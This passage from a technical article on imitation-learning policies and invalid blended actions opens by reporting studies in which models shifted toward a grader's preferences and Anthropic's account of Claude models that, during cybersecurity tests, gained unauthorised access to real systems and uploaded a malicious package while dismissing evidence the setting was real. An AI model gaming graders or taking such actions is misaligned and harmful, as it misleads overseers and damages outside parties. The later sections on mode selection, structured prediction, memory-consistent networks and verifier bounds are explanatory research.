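The task was the same in every column, so its resemblance to earlier coding tasks can't explain why the late copies behaved so differently. Their belief about the grader did change, and the late version was much more sensitive to it. The choice was often explicit in the model's written reasoning.

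The absolute rates are harder to interpret than the differences. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early version did before it read any documents, perhaps because both sets of documents drew attention to honesty. The late copy that read about finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, close to the late version's original rate, so those documents had little effect. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty almost stopped the other late copy from breaking its promise.

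The tendency also appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where later versions of o3 increasingly adopted the coding style they believed the grader preferred. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the result may not hold for all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

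### Agents that broke into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and secret information to retrieve. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available. The situation therefore looked like a familiar exercise, except that internet access made the models' actions harmful.

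The models acted coherently, working towards the goal they had been given throughout runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository after overcoming several obstacles to opening an account there. Anthropic describes the models as reckless in pursuing the task and biased in their reasoning, dismissing or misreading evidence that their surroundings were real. Blending would instead be expected to produce malformed commands, or attacks that combined parts of two methods and accomplished neither.

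To test this, Anthropic restarted the models at points in the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw individual outputs from the run without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model in the middle of the task.

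Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Two models can thus take the same harmful action for different reasons, and the researchers saw the difference only when they changed the situation.

The incidents are strong evidence that blending didn't cause these particular actions, but they don't rule out replay. A model with long experience of simulated exercises might treat every machine it can reach as part of the game, and so replay a whole strategy instead of a single movement. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Such reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate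 test.

The incidents also can't show how common coherent failures are compared with incoherent ones. Anthropic found the incidents by searching a very large number of transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, then looking for serious harm. An agent that mixes two methods into a command that doesn't run rarely breaks into anything, so this kind of search would miss it.

In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real setting is uncertain. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this severe, and none had combined mixed signals about whether an exercise was real with a task that had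 no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added a test that does.

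## How can an invalid mixture be prevented or caught before it is executed?

Engineers can prevent most invalid mixtures or catch them before the agent acts. They can make the policy choose one manoeuvre before it works out the details, search only among valid actions, keep the output close to a stored case, or test a proposed action and repair it. Each method needs information that demonstrations don't fully supply, such as the number of modes or the exact position of an obstacle. None of these methods alone stops an agent from choosing the wrong remembered action and carrying it out competently.

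### Choosing a mode first

A mixture model predicts several bell curves over actions, each with a weight. The policy picks one curve at random according to the weights, then draws an action from it. With curves centred on swerves of −1 and +1, the car usually goes left or right. But if each curve has a standard deviation of 0.25, about 2 percent of draws fall in the tails between −0.5 and +0.5, where the car hits the obstacle. Using the centre of the chosen curve avoids this but removes the variety among swerves to the same side.

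*Behavior Transformers* (2022) describes a policy that sorts the demonstrated actions into $k$ clusters before training. The network predicts a probability for each cluster and a continuous correction to the cluster's centre. It might choose the cluster at +1 and add 0.1 because the obstacle is wide. Engineers have to choose $k$, and with a single cluster, the centre is 0 and the car drives straight ahead again. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024) explains that too few clusters merge separate modes and too many split one mode, and that simple clustering may miss important structure in long action chunks.

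An energy-based policy learns a score for every pair of situation and action, then searches for the action with the lowest score. The score can change smoothly while the best action jumps. Take

$$E(s, a) = (a^2 - 1)^2 - s\,a$$

where $s$ is the obstacle's position and $a$ is the swerve. When $s$ is slightly above 0, the lowest score is near $a = +1$, and when $s$ is slightly below 0, it is near $a = -1$. The policy never outputs the values in between. In exchange, it has to search for an action at every decision, and a poor search can stop at the wrong one.

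*VFP* (Zhai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a discrete choice with a flow policy made up of several small flow networks, called experts. The policy draws a random code for the situation, a gating network uses the code to give each expert a weight, and only the expert with the highest weight generates the action. In training, each expert's errors count in proportion to its weight, so different experts specialise in different routes.

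| Policy | Refinement steps | Simulated obstacle avoidance | Real obstacle avoidance | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | 1 | 2% | 0 of 10 | 17.7 ms |
| Diffusion | 10 | 89% | 6 of 10 | 87.7 ms |
| VFP | 1 | 91% | 8 of 10 | 18.7 ms |

The plain flow policy's failure is weak evidence about flow policies that take more steps, because in ordinary flow matching a single step from pure noise ends at the average of the demonstrated actions. The flow policy of Datres and colleagues took 10 steps and always succeeded on a similar task with two routes. So the discrete choice mainly saved time here, since VFP did about as well as the diffusion policy in a fifth of the time.

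On a real task where two arms had to nest one cup in another, the plain flow policy raised both hands to similar heights and moved them towards the middle, and the cups collided or fell. VFP gave each arm its own role but still succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials. Adding experts improved performance up to a point, but too many lowered it and made training unstable, probably because the gating network could no longer assign them well.

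Soh and Lim's lower bounds don't apply to a discrete choice because it isn't continuous. A small change in the code can switch the policy from the left-hand expert to the right-hand one without passing through the movements in between. Soh and Lim recommend such hybrid designs, but they note that avoiding invalid actions then depends on whatever picks the mode. If a box blocks the right-hand route and the gating network still picks that route in 5 percent of runs, the robot drives into the box in those runs, even though its movement is smooth. An expert that has learned two routes can also still blend them.

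*VQActFlow* (2026) chooses among stored action codes gradually. Its flow moves towards a weighted average of the codes, and one code comes to dominate as the policy assigns it more of the probability. Engineers can therefore see and influence the preference during generation, which they couldn't do if the policy chose only at the last step. The early steps still move towards a blend, so the method depends on one code becoming dominant before generation ends.

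### Searching only among valid actions

Structured prediction is the branch of machine learning that deals with outputs that have internal rules, such as rankings, sequences or the joint angles of an arm. Ciliberto, Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *A Consistent Regularization Approach for Structured Prediction*, analyse a rule that uses the same ingredients as a blend but can return only a valid output:

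$$\hat f(x) = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i(x)\,\Delta(y, y_i), \qquad \alpha(x) = (K + n\lambda I)^{-1} K_x$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of valid outputs, $y_i$ is the action in stored case $i$, and the loss $\Delta(y, y_i)$ measures how bad it would be to output $y$ if $y_i$ were right. The weights come from a kernel, where $K$ holds the similarities between the $n$ training inputs and $K_x$ holds the query's similarity to each of them. The parameter $\lambda$ limits how closely the weights fit noise in the data.

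If the loss is squared distance, the weights add up to 1 and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every real number, this rule returns the weighted average. With a weight of 0.4 on a swerve of −1 metre and 0.6 on a swerve of +1 metre, it returns a swerve of +0.2 metres, which causes a collision. If $\mathcal{Y}$ contains only swerves of at least half a metre in either direction, the rule returns +0.5 metres, the valid swerve closest to the average.

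The two-link arm from earlier shows why the loss matters as much as the set. The arm had to reach (1, 1), and its two demonstrations had joint angles of (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°). Suppose $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every pose within the joint limits and the loss compares joint angles. With equal weights, the rule returns the same straight arm as plain averaging, which breaks no joint limit but overshoots the target. Now let the loss compare hand positions instead:

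$$\Delta(y, y_i) = \|\text{hand}(y) - \text{hand}(y_i)\|^2$$

Both demonstrations put the hand at (1, 1), so the total loss is zero only at the two demonstrated poses. The rule returns one of them, depending on where the search starts. The straight arm is the worst starting point because small changes to either joint move the hand sideways, not towards the target, so a search that follows the slope of the loss would never leave that pose.

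Marconi, Camoriano and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Prediction for CRiSP Inverse Kinematics Learning with Misspecified Robot Models*, applied this rule to simulated arms. They started each search from the previous pose on the path, which favours smooth movement. One arm had five links of 2 metres each, and the team trained every method on 25,000 random poses. These are the position errors on two test paths:

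| Method | Figure of eight | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on joint angles | 88 cm | 81 cm |
| Structured prediction, joint-angle loss | 80 cm | 54 cm |
| Structured prediction, hand-position loss | 0.05 cm | 0.04 cm |

The successful version needs a formula for where the hand ends up, but the formula can be slightly wrong. When Marconi and colleagues added an error of one degree to every joint in the formula for a seven-joint arm, this version had a position error of 7 millimetres on a spiral path, compared with 28 for a standard solver using the same faulty formula. But each prediction took 0.7 seconds, which is too slow for most real-time control, while the standard solver took about 0.0001 seconds.

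Every output is guaranteed to obey the constraints engineers have put into $\mathcal{Y}$, provided the search respects them. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of training examples grows. This result assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the training data, so it offers little assurance when they don't. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) adds that this kind of training ignores the structure of the outputs, which the system uses only when it makes a prediction.

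### Valid software commands

The same rule works for commands. In an earlier example, the valid commands were "A B", "C D" and "E D", with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent. If those shares are the weights and the loss is the number of wrong slots, the invalid command "A D" has the lowest expected loss, at 1.0. "C D" and "E D" score 1.1, and "A B" scores 1.2. Restricting the search to valid commands rules out "A D" and leaves a tie between "C D" and "E D". If the loss instead counts any imperfect command as a total failure, "A B" is the best choice because it is the most common.

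A language model can't score every possible command, so grammar-constrained decoding enforces the rules one token at a time. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid command, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. If the grammar allows only "B" after "A", a model that had a 2 percent chance of writing "A D" can no longer write it. Engineers have to write the grammar, and the check adds computation at every token.

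Restricting the model's output to a grammar can turn a malformed command into a valid but wrong one. Suppose the only valid commands are "A B" and "C D", and the model should write "C D" but starts with "A". Without the grammar, it might continue with "D" and cause an error that reveals the mistake. With the grammar, it has to finish with "B", and the agent carries out a valid command that the task didn't call for.

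A grammar also doesn't block a call to the wrong tool if the arguments fit that tool's format. A list of real package names would at first have blocked the invented name "react-codeshift", but a check against the live registry would have accepted it once Eriksen had registered it. An attacker could have registered it too.

### Staying near a stored case

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, limit how far a network can move away from the nearest stored action. Their method selects a set of representative training cases, called memories. For a situation $x$ at distance $d$ from its nearest memory, the output is

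$$f(x) = e^{-\lambda d}\,f_{\text{NN}}(x) + L\,\bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda d}\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(f_\theta(x)\bigr)$$

where $f_{\text{NN}}(x)$ is the action stored in the nearest memory, $f_\theta$ is an ordinary neural network, and $\sigma$ squeezes the network's output to between −1 and 1. Actions range from $-L$ to $L$. When $\lambda = 0$, the policy is pure nearest-neighbour lookup. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches a free network.

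Suppose $L = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and the nearest memory contains a swerve of +1. At a distance of 0.1 from that memory, the output must lie between 0.81 and 1, whatever the network has learned. The car is sure to clear the obstacle by the required half metre up to a distance of about 0.29, but beyond that it could collide. The output can also jump, because $f_{\text{NN}}$ changes abruptly where a different memory becomes the nearest. If a left-hand and a right-hand memory are both 0.1 away at that point, the output skips everything between −0.81 and +0.81. The method therefore rules out this kind of blend where memories are dense, but not in the gaps between them, where unfamiliar situations are more likely to fall.

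Let $d^*$ be the greatest distance from any possible situation to its nearest memory. Sridhar and colleagues prove that two policies with the same memories and settings can differ by at most $2L(1 - e^{-\lambda d^*})$. From this they derive a limit on how much reward the policy loses compared with the expert:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min\bigl\{H,\; H^2\,|A|\,L\,(1 - e^{-\lambda d^*})\bigr\}$$

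Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $H$ is the number of steps and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and an expert whose behaviour fits the formula for $f$.

The limit is rarely informative. With 100 steps, two actions and $L = 1$, it improves on the trivial limit of 100 only if $1 - e^{-\lambda d^*}$ is below 0.005, which means every possible situation must lie within about $0.005/\lambda$ of a memory. A tiny $\lambda$ would meet this condition, but it would make the policy almost pure lookup, and few experts act that way.

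Sridhar and colleagues report more encouraging benchmark results, including on simulated robot-hand tasks with 25 human demonstrations each. Adding memories to a simple network gave 33 percent more reward than the best competing method on a pen-turning task, and 27 percent more on a simulated driving task. Memories also improved transformer and diffusion policies. Storing about 10 to 20 percent of the data worked best, and performance fell towards that of plain lookup as the share approached 100 percent. The published version adds a simulated kitchen, for ten tasks in all. These tests measured reward rather than invalid mixtures, so the gains may have come mostly from smaller errors that had less chance to accumulate.

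Later robot policies rely on stored cases even more directly. The lookup table from He and colleagues replays one demonstration, and the k-NN policy from Grachev and colleagues averages several. Neither has a network that can adjust the retrieved action within a fixed limit.

### Repairing a proposed action

The remaining methods add the revise step that a plain neural network lacks. The simplest is projection, which replaces an invalid action with the nearest valid one. It suits small errors, such as a grasp that is a few millimetres off, because the nearest valid grasp is probably the intended one. Soh and Lim suggest using a low-level controller or touch sensors to move an action back onto the set of feasible contacts, or describing actions in coordinates that can represent only feasible ones.

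Projection is less reliable for a blend. It changes a swerve of +0.05 to +0.5 and a swerve of −0.05 to −0.5, so the car can alternate between left and right, as it can with any steep switch. The repaired action also lies on the edge of the valid set, so engineers have to add a safety margin. Projection also requires knowing where the obstacle is.

An agent can run a proposed movement in a simulator, which tests more than the position of a single action. If something goes wrong in the simulation, the agent can reject the movement and try another. Simulation takes time and catches only the problems that the simulator models. It also helps little if every new proposal is nearly the same, which is one reason to record several expert actions per situation.

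### When more attempts help

Soh and Lim analyse an agent that proposes a complete plan, asks a verifier whether the plan is valid, and repeats this up to $q$ times. It carries out the first plan that the verifier accepts and does nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a proposal is valid, $c$ the probability that the verifier accepts a valid plan, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that it accepts an invalid one. Then

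$$P(\text{invalid plan}) \le q\,\varepsilon\,(1-\rho), \qquad P(\text{no plan}) \le (1 - c\,\rho)^q$$

More attempts reduce the risk of ending with no plan, but they also give the verifier more chances to accept a bad one. To keep these risks below $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it is enough to choose $q$ in the range

$$\frac{\log \beta}{\log(1 - c\,\rho)} \le q \le \frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho)}$$

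For example, suppose a task has 15 steps and the agent gets each one right 90 percent of the time, so about 21 percent of its plans are valid. If the verifier accepts 90 percent of valid plans and 0.2 percent of invalid ones, any limit from 15 to 31 attempts keeps both risks below 5 percent. If it instead accepts 1 percent of invalid plans, the maximum falls to 6 attempts, which is below the minimum of 15, so no limit keeps both risks below 5 percent.

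That range is cautious, because it counts every allowed attempt even though the agent usually stops earlier. If the error rates are exactly as stated, one can calculate the actual risk. The following figures use the verifier that accepts 1 percent of invalid plans:

| Steps in the task | Valid proposals | Attempts until the verifier accepts one, on average | Accepted plans that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
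| 5 | 59% | 1.9 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 21% | 5.2 | 4.1% |
| 45 | 0.9% | 56 | 56% |

On the longest task, the verifier rejects 99 percent of invalid plans, but more than half of the plans it accepts are still invalid. Valid plans are so rare that the invalid ones it misses outnumber the valid ones it accepts. Further attempts don't change that proportion.

Soh and Lim show that the number of attempts an agent needs on longer tasks depends on how quickly its proposals improve. If the share of valid proposals grows only polynomially with the number of attempts, the agent needs exponentially many attempts as tasks get longer. If the share multiplies by a constant factor with each attempt, the number of attempts needs to grow only in proportion to the length of the task. Tree search can achieve this faster improvement by discarding every plan that begins with a step already known to be bad.

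The agent can also check the plan in parts. If it splits the 45-step task into nine parts of five steps and verifies each before continuing, it needs about 17 attempts in total, and the chance of accepting at least one invalid part falls to about 7 percent. This assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on short parts and that a valid part never leads to a dead end.

### A valid copy of the wrong case

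Suppose a user asks a robot for salad dressing, but the robot reaches for a can of soup, as it did in training. A mode selector could choose a clean grasp of the can, and a structured decoder would return joint angles that reach it. Projection would leave the movement unchanged because it is already valid, and a simulator that checks only for collisions would find none. A memory-consistent network might make the error worse by holding the arm close to the remembered grasp.

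| Method | Blend of two modes | Narrow miss | Valid replay of the wrong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a mode first | Prevents most | Can leave it | Leaves it |
| Searching among valid actions | Prevents it if the constraints are complete | Prevents it if the constraints are precise | Leaves it unless the constraints include the goal |
| Staying near a stored case | Prevents it only near a memory | Can leave it | Leaves it and may reinforce it |
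| Checking and repairing | Catches it if the model of the world is right | Often repairs it | Catches it only by checking the goal |

Counterfactual training addresses the cause of the wrong choice, but only for distinctions that the new data contain. At run time, a verifier would have to compare the expected result with the instruction. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. Completing the washing movements doesn't show that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own test.

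Such a verifier may be a trained model with the same weakness as the policy. If it also mistakes the soup for salad dressing, it will accept the wrong grasp every time. Soh and Lim's calculation assumes a low chance of error on each invalid plan, so a verifier with 99 percent average accuracy can still violate that assumption.
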